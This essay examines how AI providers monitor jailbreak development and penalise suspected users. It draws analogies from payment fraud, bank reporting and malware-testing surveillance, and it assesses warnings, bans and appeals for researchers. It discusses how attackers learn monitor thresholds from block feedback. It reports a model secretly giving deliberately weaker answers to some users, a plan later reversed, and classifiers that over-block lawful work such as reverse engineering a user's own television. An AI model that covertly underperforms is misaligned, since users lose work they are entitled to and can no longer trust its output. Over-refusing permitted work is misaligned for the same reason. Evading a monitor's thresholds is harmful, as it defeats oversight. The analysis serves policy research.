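Stripe's fraud system as a whole blocks about 0.1% of legitimate payments, according to VegaStack. That is the same false positive rate as the invented detector in the earlier base-rate example. Stripe's mistakes are much easier to tolerate, partly because fraud is far more common than jailbreak development and partly because a shopper whose payment fails can try another card.

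### What a fraud team learns from its mistakes

When a cardholder disputes a charge, the processor learns that the payment was probably fraudulent. ByteByteGo's *How Stripe Detects Fraudulent Transactions Within 100 ms* explains that Stripe receives this information automatically and uses it to train its detectors. A fraudulent payment that the system approved becomes a new example of what it missed.

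Payment processors get incomplete feedback from disputes. If a fraudster tests a stolen card only by saving it, there is no charge for the cardholder to dispute. Card networks don't tell processors which transactions were tests either, so Stripe had to develop its own way of labeling them before it could train a detector. Blocked payments don't lead to disputes, so a processor can't tell directly whether it was right to block them. It could let through a small random sample of suspicious payments and see how many cardholders complain, at the cost of some refunds. An AI provider could hardly do the same with requests for help making nerve agents, and even if it did, no one would report which requests had been malicious.

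Processors also benefit from seeing many businesses at once. ByteByteGo reports that 90% of the cards on Stripe's network have appeared at more than one merchant. If someone tests a card at a flower shop and then uses it at an electronics store, neither store sees anything unusual, but Stripe may see both transactions. In American Banker's *How Stripe 'teaches' tech to beat the payments fraud exam*, the fraud analyst David Mattei says this broad view is very helpful for detecting card testing. AI providers have no equivalent of a card network, though some share information about model extraction.

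Visa holds merchants partly responsible for card tests on their websites. Since April 2025, it has classed card testing at a merchant as excessive if the merchant has at least 300,000 confirmed test transactions and they make up at least 20% of its total, according to Solidgate, a payment company. A retailer with 400,000 tests among 10 million transactions would stay within the rule, because tests would be only 4% of its total.

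AI providers could use a similar rule for business accounts. Requiring both a high count and a high share of suspicious requests would protect large businesses, as well as a small one that has a few such requests in one afternoon.

A legitimate business that repeatedly retries failed subscription payments can produce the same burst of declined charges as card testing, and Stripe advises businesses to retry carefully. They can easily do so, since nobody's work depends on retrying thousands of cards in an hour. Equivalent advice wouldn't work for a safety researcher, because a few widely spaced attempts won't show how well a safeguard resists attack.

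### Banks and suspicious customers

Bank monitoring for money laundering is a closer match, because most of the behavior that looks suspicious is legal. In the United States it usually works like this:

1. Software compares a customer's transactions with a set of rules and with the customer's past behavior. Large cash deposits, or money that arrives and leaves within hours, may raise an alert.
2. An analyst reviews the alert and either dismisses it or opens a case.
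3. If the case still looks suspicious, the bank files a suspicious activity report with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), generally within 30 days of detecting the facts.
4. The bank decides whether to keep the customer.

A bank that files a suspicious activity report is not allowed to tell the customer, because a launderer who knew of it could move the money or destroy evidence. The law also protects banks from lawsuits over these reports. A bank can be fined for missing a launderer but is very unlikely to suffer for an unnecessary report, so it has good reason to file when in doubt. FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in its 2023 fiscal year.

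Few alerts seem to lead anywhere. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed 19 banks about their work in 2017. They had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that kept track, the median share of reports that prompted a follow-up from law enforcement was 4%. If that share applied to all 640,000 reports, about 26,000 would have led to a follow-up:

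0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016, or one alert in 625

This figure is rough because it applies a median to a total. It may also understate the value of the reports, because investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. The banks that supplied the numbers would also like lighter rules. But Europol, the EU's police agency, also found in 2017 that investigators followed up only about 10% of the reports filed in Europe.

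Like AI providers, banks therefore seldom find out whether they were right. A bank that reports a customer and hears nothing can't tell whether the police found an innocent explanation, are still investigating, or never read the report. Without an answer, it can't use the case to train its software. Banks still have this problem after decades of being legally required to report suspicions, despite their large compliance departments.

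### When the bank closes the account

A bank that has doubts about a customer may find it cheaper to close the account than to keep investigating. In 2018, the US Government Accountability Office estimated from a survey that 80% of banks along the country's southwest border had closed accounts for reasons related to money laundering risk. The region has a lot of cash businesses and cross-border trade, which are legal but generate alerts.

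Some of those customers may have been launderers, and the survey doesn't show how many. Lawful customers have trouble defending themselves because the bank can't reveal that it filed a report. The secrecy rule doesn't cover every reason for closing an account, but a cautious bank may give no explanation at all. UK rules now partly address this. For contracts made since April 2026, payment firms must normally give 90 days' notice and a reason before closing an account, with exceptions for suspected serious crime.

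American cash-reporting rules show what can happen when authorities punish evasion without asking why people did it. Banks must report cash transactions over $10,000, and deliberately splitting a deposit to stay below that limit is a crime called structuring, even if the money was earned legally. The Internal Revenue Service used to seize money deposited this way. In 2017, the Treasury's inspector general for tax matters found that the money had come from a legal source in about nine in ten of the cases it sampled, and that some of the owners were small businesses. Congress restricted these seizures in 2019.

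AI providers' terms resemble the structuring law because they forbid getting around safeguards, whatever the purpose. The structuring example suggests that a detector can identify the forbidden conduct correctly almost every time and still mostly catch people who had no part in the crime the rule was meant to prevent.

### Malware authors who tested in public

VirusTotal, a Google-owned website, lets anyone upload a file and see which antivirus programs flag it as malicious. This helps people check suspicious attachments, but it also helps malware authors test whether a new version will be caught. Around 2014, the security researcher Brandon Dixon showed that several hacking groups were using the site this way, including groups believed to be working from China and Iran.

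Dixon used the metadata from each upload to group files that seemed to have the same author. According to Security Affairs' *Analyze VirusTotal Metadata to profile hackers*, Dixon watched for weeks and months as the groups edited their code and fewer scanners detected it. One group rewrote every line of its installation routine over three months and at one point broke its own program. Dixon could sometimes predict an attack, and victims later uploaded some of the same test files to VirusTotal.

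Graziano, Canali and colleagues (2015), in *Needles in a Haystack*, tried to automate this kind of search. They had six years of uploads to Anubis, a public service that ran suspicious programs in a sealed environment and reported what they did. The researchers narrowed the uploads down as follows:

| Step | Files left |
|---|---|
| All uploads | 32 million |
| Sent by regular users | 6 million |
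| Not part of a bulk upload | 522,000 |
| New to Symantec and VirusTotal | 214,000 |
| Not compressed or disguised by a packing tool | 121,000 |

The researchers grouped files that were at least 70% similar and had arrived within a week of each other, which gave 5,972 groups with an average of 4.5 files. A classifier trained on 157 hand-labeled groups picked out 3,038 that appeared to come from someone developing a program. Of these, 1,474 were malicious.

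So slightly less than half of the apparent development was known to be harmful. The rest may have included unidentified malware and ordinary programmers checking their work. The researchers also had an advantage that an AI provider lacks, because a program that steals passwords is malicious whoever wrote it.

A firm can also have early evidence of an attack without understanding it. Graziano and colleagues found that files used in well-known spying campaigns had reached Anubis before the campaigns became public, by a month for Stuxnet and 44 months for Regin. But Graziano later cautioned that security firms usually detect threats within hours. They had noticed these files but mislabeled them and failed to connect them to the campaigns. An AI provider could similarly block a thousand strange prompts without realizing that they belonged to one project.

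Engadget's *Hackers are using Google's antivirus tool to test their attacks* (2014) pointed out that publicity might teach careless groups to hide. Many criminals already had a private alternative in Scan4you, which had been running since at least 2009 and, unlike legitimate scanners, promised not to share uploaded files with antivirus companies. One customer used it to test malware that later stole about 40 million card numbers from a retailer, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*. Other services took its place, including AVCheck, which police seized along with three related sites in May 2025, according to The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware*.

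Jailbreak developers would find it harder to build an equivalent of Scan4you. Scan4you's operator could offer scans by ordinary antivirus products because anyone can obtain them, but a private service for testing jailbreaks would still have to send its customers' attempts to the AI provider.

### Sophos and the test devices in Chengdu

The British security company Sophos went much further than watching uploads. Its *Hunter versus Spy* (October 2024) announced "Pacific Rim", a report on the company's five-year contest with hackers based in China who had been attacking its firewalls, the devices that control traffic in and out of a network.

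Sophos' *Pacific Rim timeline* (2024) describes how attackers broke into many customers' firewalls in April 2020. Sophos sent out an emergency update that fixed the vulnerability and made the firewalls report more about their own activity. Within a day, the new data led Sophos analysts to a device in Chengdu, China, on which someone had been testing parts of the attack since February. Trial licenses registered under the same name led them to more devices.

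The analysts then looked for other devices that behaved as if they were in a test laboratory. These devices restarted often, repeatedly went back to older software versions and had almost nothing connected to them. Firewalls in normal office use don't usually behave this way, so these signs separated developers from customers fairly well.

Next, Sophos built a program, which it called a kernel implant, that could copy files and logs from a device without the user noticing. Sophos first installed it on a suspected attacker's device on July 9, 2020. On July 27, Sophos used the implant to discover a new attack under development that gave complete control of a firewall. The next day, analysts found that someone had already used the attack against a law firm and an IT company. By July 30, Sophos had sent a fix to every vulnerable device, along with several unrelated fixes so the attackers would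 not notice what it had found.

Even with a program running on the developer's own machine, Sophos was slightly too late for two customers, though probably early enough for thousands of others. In August it found another hidden tool on a test device, could not find it anywhere else, and added protection against it before any known attack with it.

Genkin and Devanny (2025), in *The ‘Pacific Rim’ Campaign*, say the operation deprived the attackers of nine previously unknown flaws and eight hidden malware tools. They say the time needed to develop each attack rose from days in 2020 to more than a year by 2022. These results come from Sophos's own account, and other things changed over those years, but they are the best evidence from any of these fields that watching developers can make attacks harder. The attackers adapted by interfering with the firewalls' reports and by turning to devices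 that no longer received updates.

### Who gave Sophos permission?

Jürgen Schmidt, who heads the security section of the German technology publisher heise, objected strongly to what Sophos did. In *Sophos and the broken vow*, he accuses the company of collecting data from all its customers under the pretext of improving its products, then secretly installing spyware on the devices of those it suspected. He asks who may do this, for what purposes, and who decides in each case. He also asks whether a manufacturer could use the same method against people who pirate films.

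Schmidt also notes that Sophos did not indicate that the people it watched had attacked anyone themselves. They appear to have been security researchers who looked for flaws. Sophos suspected that they reported these to the Chinese government, as Chinese law requires. They had apparently reported some flaws to Sophos too, which paid for at least one report.

Someone who reports a finished attack may still not have honest intent. The day before Sophos learned of the April 2020 attack, someone in Chengdu reported a different critical flaw in the same product. Sophos had little confidence that the two were connected, but a person can report one flaw and keep or sell another. An AI provider should probably treat a reported jailbreak as evidence of honest intent, but not as proof.

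Ross McKerchar, Sophos's security chief, told The Stack in *The “Hacking Back” Hullabaloo* that the company knew it was taking unusual steps and had worked closely with lawyers and government agencies. He said the license agreement was part of the legal basis, in an interview described in *Sophos' Five-Year-Long Cyber Knife Fight With Chinese APTs* (Uren, 2024). Genkin and Devanny add that Sophos kept to devices on trial licenses, which were unlikely to be protecting a real business. To avoid discouraging honest research, it also chose to watch people who were building working attacks, not those who were only looking for flaws.

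That last distinction would be very useful to AI providers, but it doesn't apply well to jailbreaks. In ordinary software, finding a flaw and turning it into a working attack are separate jobs that can each take weeks, whereas with a jailbreak they are nearly the same job, because the text that demonstrates the flaw is usually the attack.

AI providers have less to justify in one respect, because attempted attacks reach their own systems and they don't need to install anything on a user's machine. Schmidt's question about who decides still applies fully to them.

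### Eighty-four minutes at Huntress

In 2025, an attacker researching antivirus products clicked on an advertisement for Huntress, an American security firm, and installed a free trial on the computer they used for attacks. Huntress's software sends data from a customer's machine to analysts who look for signs of a break-in. The software soon raised alerts about malware, and the analysts noticed the computer had the same unusual name as one they had seen in earlier attacks.

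The browser history covered about three months of the attacker's activity, including research on banks and property companies, visits to services that hide a user's location, and attempts to automate the work with AI tools. Huntress also studied the network the attacker used and found signs of access to 2,471 people's accounts over two weeks, though its other detectors had already caught many of these break-ins.

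When Huntress published the story in September, some readers were more alarmed by the company's monitoring than by the attacker. Critics called it a "complete invasion of privacy", according to SC Media. Snehal Antani, who runs the security firm Horizon3.ai, asked whether a company should have to alert the authorities once it moves from responding to an incident to gathering intelligence. Techzine reported that others thought the monitoring was justified because the attacker had installed the product voluntarily and was clearly malicious.

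Huntress replied that all products of this kind collect such data and that it discloses this in its terms. It also corrected the first version of its story, which had suggested that the attacker might have removed the software. Huntress's own analysts had removed it after 84 minutes, once they were sure who they were dealing with. Those 84 minutes of access had been enough to copy months of history.

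The analysts were confident because the computer's name tied it to earlier crimes. Without that link, a machine full of hacking tools might have belonged to a professional security tester. If the user had been a tester, the analysts would have seen just as much of their browser history before finding out.

### Cloud companies that allow attacks

Cloud providers have had to decide how to handle customers who deliberately attack systems. AWS lets customers run penetration tests, or simulated break-ins, without asking first, as long as they target their own systems on a published list of its services. It forbids some methods, such as flooding a system with traffic, because they could affect other customers. More elaborate exercises, such as imitating an attacker who controls a network of infected machines, need approval. Microsoft stopped requiring advance approval for tests on its Azure cloud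 in 2017.

Unlike most AI providers' terms, these rules let a tester find out beforehand whether a test is allowed. They also leave the cloud company free to monitor everything and to step in if a test gets out of control.

But the permission depends on who owns the target. A customer may attack the website it has built on AWS but not the systems AWS uses to run the cloud. By the same logic, a bank could test whether its own Claude-based assistant reveals account details, but not Claude's safeguards against weapons questions, which belong to Anthropic. A cloud test that goes wrong also mostly harms the customer who ran it, whereas a successful jailbreak may produce instructions that endanger other people.

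An AI provider could still adopt similar rules. It could publish a list of harmless targets that anyone may attack at any volume, such as getting the model to reveal a planted password, and require approval for topics where a successful attack would itself be dangerous. Attacks on the harmless targets would not fully test the safeguards against weapons requests, because a provider may use separate classifiers for those.

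### What AI providers can borrow

The practices differ most in three respects that determine how much harm a mistaken flag does and whether anyone will notice it:

| What the company watches for | Innocent people who do the same | How the company learns it was right | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card testing | Very few | Disputed charges, with gaps | Card network rules |
| Money laundering | Many | Seldom, from the police | Bank regulators |
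| Attacks on Sophos firewalls | Some researchers | The same attack appears at a customer | Lawyers and agencies the company consulted |
| Jailbreak development | Many researchers and curious users | Seldom | Very little |

The payment industry has the best numbers, and AI providers can copy several of its methods, including limits that tighten with each failure and detectors that a company can update within an hour. But they shouldn't expect the same accuracy. Stripe could reach 97% partly because card testing is almost always a crime, so recognizing the behavior is usually enough. An AI provider that recognized jailbreaking just as well would still have to work out what the person wanted.

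Providers could make up for some of the missing feedback. Their red teams can work from accounts that the monitoring staff don't know about, which would show how many attack developers the system misses. To estimate how many harmless people the system flags, a provider could ask a random sample of flagged users to explain their work and have someone outside the company check the answers. Neither method would be as informative as a disputed charge, since flagged users can lie about their work, but both would be better than counting bans.

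Banks are legally required to monitor, and examiners can inspect how they do it. AI providers have no such duty and mostly set their own rules, so a wrongly flagged user usually has nobody to complain to except the company that raised the flag. But legal duties alone would not make the flags more accurate. If a law punished AI providers for missing attackers but not for reporting harmless users, they would probably report in bulk, as banks do. A law that required monitoring would also need to penalize false alarms.

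Sophos and Dixon learned as much as they did because they kept watching the developer instead of cutting them off immediately. An AI provider that bans an account after 20 flags sees only those 20 flagged attempts and then has to find the same person again. If it quietly leaves the account open, it may see the whole method and can train its classifiers against it, but a real attacker also gets more chances to succeed. Researchers are probably better off being watched than banned, as long as the provider doesn't collect more data than it already has. Quiet observation makes the most sense where a successful attack would do little damage, and the least where one complete answer could help someone build a weapon.

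## Warnings, bans and their effect on independent researchers

Most of the ways a provider can respond to a flag are milder than a ban. They differ in how much they reveal to an attacker and in how much they hurt an innocent user:

| Response | What the user learns | What an attacker learns | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the request | This request failed, and sometimes why | This version doesn't work | One answer |
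| Switch to a weaker model | The same, if the provider says so | The same | A worse answer, or a spoiled experiment if the switch is secret |
| Warn | The provider objects to something the account did | It may be time to change accounts | Worry, and perhaps lawful work |
| Watch quietly | Nothing | Nothing | Privacy, and any chance to correct the mistake |
| Restrict for a time | The account has crossed a threshold | Roughly where the threshold is | Days or weeks of work |
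| Ban | The account is gone | The same as for a restriction | Everything that depended on the account |
| Report to the police | Possibly nothing at first | Possibly nothing at first | An investigation of an innocent person |

A block does the least harm to an innocent user, but it gives an attacker the information needed to search for a jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute's automated search needed to know only whether the classifier had flagged each attempt. Restrictions can also reveal the provider's threshold. An attacker who sacrifices three accounts and sees each one cut off after its 20th blocked request knows to stop at 19. The provider can vary the threshold or wait a few days before acting, but this also makes it harder for an innocent user to work out what went wrong.

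Switching to a weaker model is a compromise that both OpenAI and Anthropic use. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a post on a personal blog, reports that in April 2026 OpenAI's programming tool Codex sent suspicious requests to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker hacking skills. Users could see the change in a notice and in the API's logs. If an account was flagged repeatedly, OpenAI could send all the account's requests to the weaker model.

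Anthropic's Claude Code reruns a flagged cybersecurity request on Opus 4.8 and stays on that model until the user switches back. The company's documentation, quoted in the German article *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus* (Cornelißen, 2026), describes this as "expected routing for these domains, not an account flag". That distinction protects innocent users, because Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. If those blocks counted toward a ban, users could be banned for making such requests.

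Providers can also give users advice that conflicts with their own monitoring. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* advises people whose request has failed to try again with a narrower scope and less detail. This is sensible advice for a nurse or a programmer, but account-level monitors also look for several reworded copies of a refused request. A provider that gives this advice should make sure its monitor ignores the first few retries.

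When OpenAI bans a user, it aims to cut off access immediately, and it may close the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The policies it enforces this way include a rule against trying to circumvent safeguards, so a researcher who runs jailbreak tests on a separate account can't count on keeping their ordinary one.

OpenAI reports users to the police only for imminent and credible threats to other people, though it doesn't require the user to have named a target, a method and a time. Testing a jailbreak shouldn't meet that standard. A tester who plays a violent character convincingly might come closer, which is a good reason to have a person read the whole conversation before OpenAI contacts the police.

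### Answers made worse in secret

In June 2026, Anthropic tried responding to flagged use without letting users or attackers know they had been flagged. The system card for Claude Fable 5, a 319-page document about the model's abilities and risks, disclosed that Fable would deliberately give weaker help to people doing frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models.

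*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original text. Anthropic planned to weaken some answers by altering users' prompts, adjusting the model's internal activity or slightly modifying the model. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. At least 30% of those organizations' answers would have been weakened if they had sent an average amount of traffic and received all the weakened answers, but they probably send more traffic than average, which would lower the share.

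A hidden filter that weakens a model's answers could ruin an evaluation. If a model answers 120 of 200 questions about training software correctly, a researcher will report a score of 60% without knowing whether a filter lowered it. Critics worried that the restrictions on Anthropic's Fable would prevent academics from benchmarking it, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

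The reaction was fierce, and some of it came from people who usually side with Anthropic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling the company "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the argument that labs use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, a problem that more openness wouldn't solve.

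*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's reason for hiding the safeguard, which is a serious one. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time, while a hidden one can be narrower and make fewer mistakes. The same reasoning applies to jailbreaks, since an attacker who can't tell which attempts failed learns little from them.

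The company nevertheless gave up the secrecy a day after the release and apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff". The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company's apps now send flagged requests to an Opus model and notify the user. The API blocks the request and returns a reason, unless the customer has chosen an automatic switch to another model.

Anthropic kept the restriction itself. In *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the company points to its ban on building competing models and to national security, since it doesn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips. Willison would have preferred it to drop this category of refusals. Lambert was more tolerant of Fable's visible filters for biology and cybersecurity, calling them frustrating but "intellectually consistent" in Interconnects'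 *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

Making the safeguard visible had a drawback. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers, Goldman reported. Filters built in a hurry can be very broad. With the biology filter, which had been visible from the start, a journalist at Understanding AI triggered a downgrade by asking "What is protein?"

Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that an update had cut biology-related switches by about 85% in the company's tests. So a visible filter can be narrowed, although Fable still wasn't usable for professional biology research.

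If a provider secretly degraded its model's answers to people developing jailbreaks, honest testers would report jailbreaks that didn't work, and outsiders could no longer trust any measurement of the safeguards. The tactic would still be especially tempting against these users, because an attacker who received convincing but wrong instructions might think the attack had worked and stop searching.

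### Warnings that leave people guessing

A warning can help people avoid a worse penalty only if they know what to change. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons before it answers. Users could see a summary of the reasoning but not the original text, and some tried to get the model to reveal the original. Futurism reported that OpenAI emailed users to say it had flagged their requests for "attempting to circumvent safeguards" and that they could lose access to the model after further violations.

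Some recipients thought the phrase "reasoning trace" had triggered the warning, and others blamed the word "reasoning" alone. Marco Figueroa, who worked on AI security at Mozilla, received the warning email after a series of jailbreaks. According to 80 Level, Figueroa complained of being on the "get banned list" and protested that the work was research.

Figueroa's warning was probably not a false positive, because OpenAI's rules forbade jailbreaking whatever the reason. People who had only used a phrase that triggered a warning were more plausibly innocent. Recipients compared their warning emails in public and soon had a plausible list of trigger words. The vague warnings therefore hid little from attackers, who could read the same posts.

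Two years later, some users still receive warnings that they can't interpret. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer describes using Codex to build a tool for exporting customer accounts from their own service. About a day after finishing, they received a warning for "Cyber Abuse". They appealed unsuccessfully, and OpenAI didn't tell them which prompt had triggered the warning, which rule applied or what to avoid in future. Someone replied on the forum and promised to pass on the suggestion of clearer warnings, but gave no timeline.

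*My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email* reports a similar warning to a user who can think of no unusual project except an editor for web pages. These reports come from the users themselves, and OpenAI may have seen something they left out. But if they are innocent, they have no way to avoid a second warning.

In its general explanation, *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?*, OpenAI lists attempts to bypass safety systems among the common causes and says that continued violations may lead to permanent deactivation. Users can appeal through a link in the email or an online form. OpenAI asks them for account details and context, but useful context is hard to provide when the company won't identify the request.

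### An owner and a television

On October 23, 2026, OpenAI banned a security researcher known as log4j for "cyber abuse". The researcher had been using Codex to reverse engineer a Samsung television (work out how its software functions without the original code). The researcher also lost about $500 of credit because of the ban, according to the Chinese news report *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (凤凰网, 2026).

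The television belonged to log4j, who denied ever using OpenAI's products to find malicious exploits and said the work had been entirely local. A classifier can't determine who owns the device from the task alone. log4j had also published the project two days earlier, so it isn't clear whether OpenAI noticed it because of the prompts or the publicity.

Other users describe similar trouble in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* (Koebler, 2026). Some say OpenAI warned or restricted them after they worked on hardware or on their own code, while users of Claude Code report refusals. On October 26, Tarun Gogineni, an engineer at OpenAI, wrote on X that "these blocks are mostly accidental" and came from difficult decision boundaries. Gogineni added that OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex and was fixing the problem.

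This was an employee's post, and Cornelißen found no official statement or change of policy. The word "mostly" also leaves some blocks unexplained. But on November 3, 11 days after the ban, OpenAI restored log4j's account and apologized by email for having "incorrectly deactivated" it. The email didn't mention reverse engineering.

An appeals process that restores an account in 11 days is far better than none. But log4j's experience may not be typical, because the case had caused an uproar among programmers before the account was restored. The case of the programmer with the export tool caused no such uproar, and OpenAI's support staff treated the first decision as final. Neither case shows how often OpenAI corrects its mistakes, and the company describes its appeals process without giving numbers. Roughly one in 35 appeals to Anthropic succeeds, but that rate doesn't show how often Anthropic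 corrects its mistakes, because it includes appeals from people who had broken the rules.

### Banned after publishing

The artist Reid Southen had a copyright dispute with Midjourney, which makes an image generator. Southen found that simple prompts could produce images nearly identical to copyrighted ones, even when the user hadn't asked for a copy. Southen told VentureBeat that Midjourney imposed three bans, at a cost of almost $300, and that the first came within eight hours after Southen investigated and posted the results. Southen said the company soon changed its terms to blame users for infringing images.

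The timing makes it look as though Midjourney was reacting to the criticism, but it could have been reacting to the prompts. Either way, other researchers could reasonably conclude that embarrassing a company is risky. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, which Southen helped write, says the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open another account.

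The same paper reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI company Inflection had also suspended accounts during public-interest research. It withholds most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't judge whether the suspensions were mistakes. The paper's review of seven companies' policies in early 2024 found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement.

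### Why a small risk can stop a project

A chilling effect is lawful activity that people give up because they fear being watched or punished. It doesn't require many bans. A researcher deciding whether to start a project might compare its value, v, with the chance of a ban, q, multiplied by what the ban would cost, L. The project is worth starting only if

v > q × L

Suppose a researcher uses an AI account to write a paper worth $2,000 to them, and depends on the same account for other work worth $20,000 a year. The paper is worth writing only if the chance of losing the account for a year is below 10%. The real chance may be 3%, but the provider doesn't publish its threshold for bans, and a researcher who thinks the chance could be anywhere from 1% to 30% may well decide against the project.

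The calculation also leaves out the benefit to the public. Finding a flaw in a model with millions of users may be worth far more than $2,000 to them, but they don't pay the researcher, who bears the whole loss from a ban. An attacker with a $10 disposable account has so little to lose that even the certainty of a ban may not deter them.

Researchers who fear a warning or ban may wait until someone else has tested what a provider will tolerate, choose a less sensitive topic or keep their results private. All of these leave the public knowing less about the model, but they would be hard to detect by counting canceled projects.

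### What researchers have reported

The most direct evidence comes from *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, which draws on informal discussions among its 23 authors and with their colleagues. It describes all three kinds of caution. Many researchers wait to see what happens to the first people who try something, then copy their methods. Some study milder attacks than they otherwise would, for instance by testing text instead of more disturbing images. Others share their findings only with close contacts because they don't know what they may publish.

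These accounts are credible, since many of the authors do this work themselves, but they can't show how common the problem is. The paper gives no count of how many people reported each experience, and its authors were campaigning for a safe harbor. They also acknowledge that their sample leaves out people who decided against safety research or were deterred from it. These people matter most to a study of chilling effects, so the paper may miss the worst cases even if it exaggerates the typical one.

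According to the same paper, OpenAI's enforcement was often lax in 2024, and its models were one of the two families that researchers tested most. Many people therefore kept testing despite the rules. Both the monitoring and the penalties have developed a good deal since then.

OpenAI accepts part of the complaint, writing that restrictions meant to prevent harm "have historically created friction for good-faith work" in cybersecurity. It doesn't say how much friction, and friction may only delay a project rather than stop it.

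Nobody appears to have measured how much AI safety research people abandon because of monitoring. A useful survey would have to include researchers who avoided testing commercial models as well as those who tested them and had trouble. A study could also check whether the number of published tests of a provider's models fell after it tightened enforcement, relative to tests of models that people can download. But researchers might have switched because the downloadable models had improved.

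### Evidence from Wikipedia and Google

Researchers have measured the effects of surveillance more carefully in other settings. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney used the disclosures as a natural experiment in *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016).

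Penney collected monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014 for 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects connected with terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs. The analysis used an interrupted time series, which fits one trend to the months before an event and another to the months after it, to check for a sudden jump or a change of direction. Views fell by roughly 20 to 30%, depending on the measure, and a rising trend became a falling one. Articles on less sensitive subjects didn't show the same pattern.

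The main weakness of Penney's study is that interest in terrorism follows the news. Views of the article on Hamas jumped during the fighting in Gaza in November 2012, which made the later decline look steeper, so Penney also ran the analysis without that article. The drop remained, but other news could have had smaller effects that are harder to remove. Page views also can't show who stopped reading or why.

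Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a similar but smaller effect in Google searches. They asked people to rate how likely various search terms were to get someone into trouble with the US government, then compared searches before and after the disclosures. Searches for the riskier terms fell a few percent below the expected level. A general change in Google use is an unlikely explanation, because they compared risky terms with harmless ones over the same period.

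PEN America, a writers' organization, surveyed about 520 American writers in 2013, and 16% said they had avoided writing or speaking about a topic because of surveillance. Writers are more like researchers than the average Wikipedia reader is, but writers who were worried about surveillance may have been more likely to respond.

These studies make it likely that monitoring deters some AI researchers too. If people stop reading encyclopedia articles they are entitled to read, researchers whose contract forbids their experiments have more reason to worry. But the 20 to 30% figure should not be applied to AI research, because a researcher may have a grant, a deadline and a strong professional interest in continuing, while someone idly curious about car bombs loses nothing by skipping the article. Researchers can also switch to another model instead of stopping.

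### Moving to models that nobody monitors

Some researchers have been switching to open models for years. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* explains that Meta's Llama models were popular for red teaming partly because researchers could run them on their own machines, without the risk of a company closing their accounts. Koebler reports that people who reverse engineer devices are now moving away from the big companies' models for similar reasons. According to Cornelißen, some security consultants have turned to open models such as GLM.

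凤凰网 reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, wanted to analyze a break-in by one of OpenAI's internal models. It first tried Claude Opus and Fable, but their safeguards flagged the attack logs as an attack and blocked many of the requests. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and reconstructed a timeline of about 17,000 actions by the attacker. Running the model locally also kept the logs and stolen credentials inside the company, so Hugging Face might have had reason to do this anyway.

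These users could have used a different model, because they wanted to understand a television or a break-in and didn't much care which model helped. But someone who wants to know whether Claude's safeguards work has to test Claude. Experiments on Llama can reveal attacks that also work on other models, but they can't test the classifiers and account monitoring around a commercial model.

Providers also lose if honest testers leave, because they receive fewer reports of flaws. If attackers stay, they will make up a larger share of the suspicious accounts, which makes the monitor look more accurate. In the earlier example of 100 attackers and 2,000 testers, attackers could make up at most 4.8% of the list. If 1,500 testers left, that limit would rise to 16.7%, although the detector hadn't improved. The provider might then mistake the drop in reports for progress.

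### How far notice and appeals would help

A provider could reduce much of this harm without monitoring any less. Appeals, for example, lower the cost of a mistaken ban. In the earlier example, losing the account for a year costs the researcher $20,000, so losing it for 11 days costs about $600. If the provider reverses half of its mistaken bans within 11 days, the average cost falls to

0.5 × $600 + 0.5 × $20,000 = $10,300

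The researcher could then accept a 19% chance of a ban instead of 10%. If the provider reversed nine out of ten bans, the average cost of a ban would be $2,540 and the researcher could accept a 79% chance. Refunding unused credit and letting banned users download their work would reduce the cost further.

Clear notice would help people avoid a ban. Providers reasonably worry that an explanation also helps attackers, but the risk depends on what they explain. An attacker already knows which requests the system blocked, so stating the rule and the date reveals little more. Identifying a conversation that seemed to succeed but that a monitor flagged later is riskier, because the attacker learns what the monitor can detect. In such cases, the provider could name the general rule and leave the details to a human reviewer on appeal.

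Graduated steps need more care because a warning that leaves the model fully available also gives an attacker time. The UK AI Security Institute broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, and a seven-day warning period is 28 times as long.

It would be safer for a provider to cut off answers about dangerous biology as soon as an account looks suspicious, but leave the rest of the service running and ban the user only after a person has reviewed the case. OpenAI's API already works somewhat like this for cybersecurity. OpenAI can temporarily suspend access to only the models that are strongest in that field, and the API returns an error code that identifies the cause.

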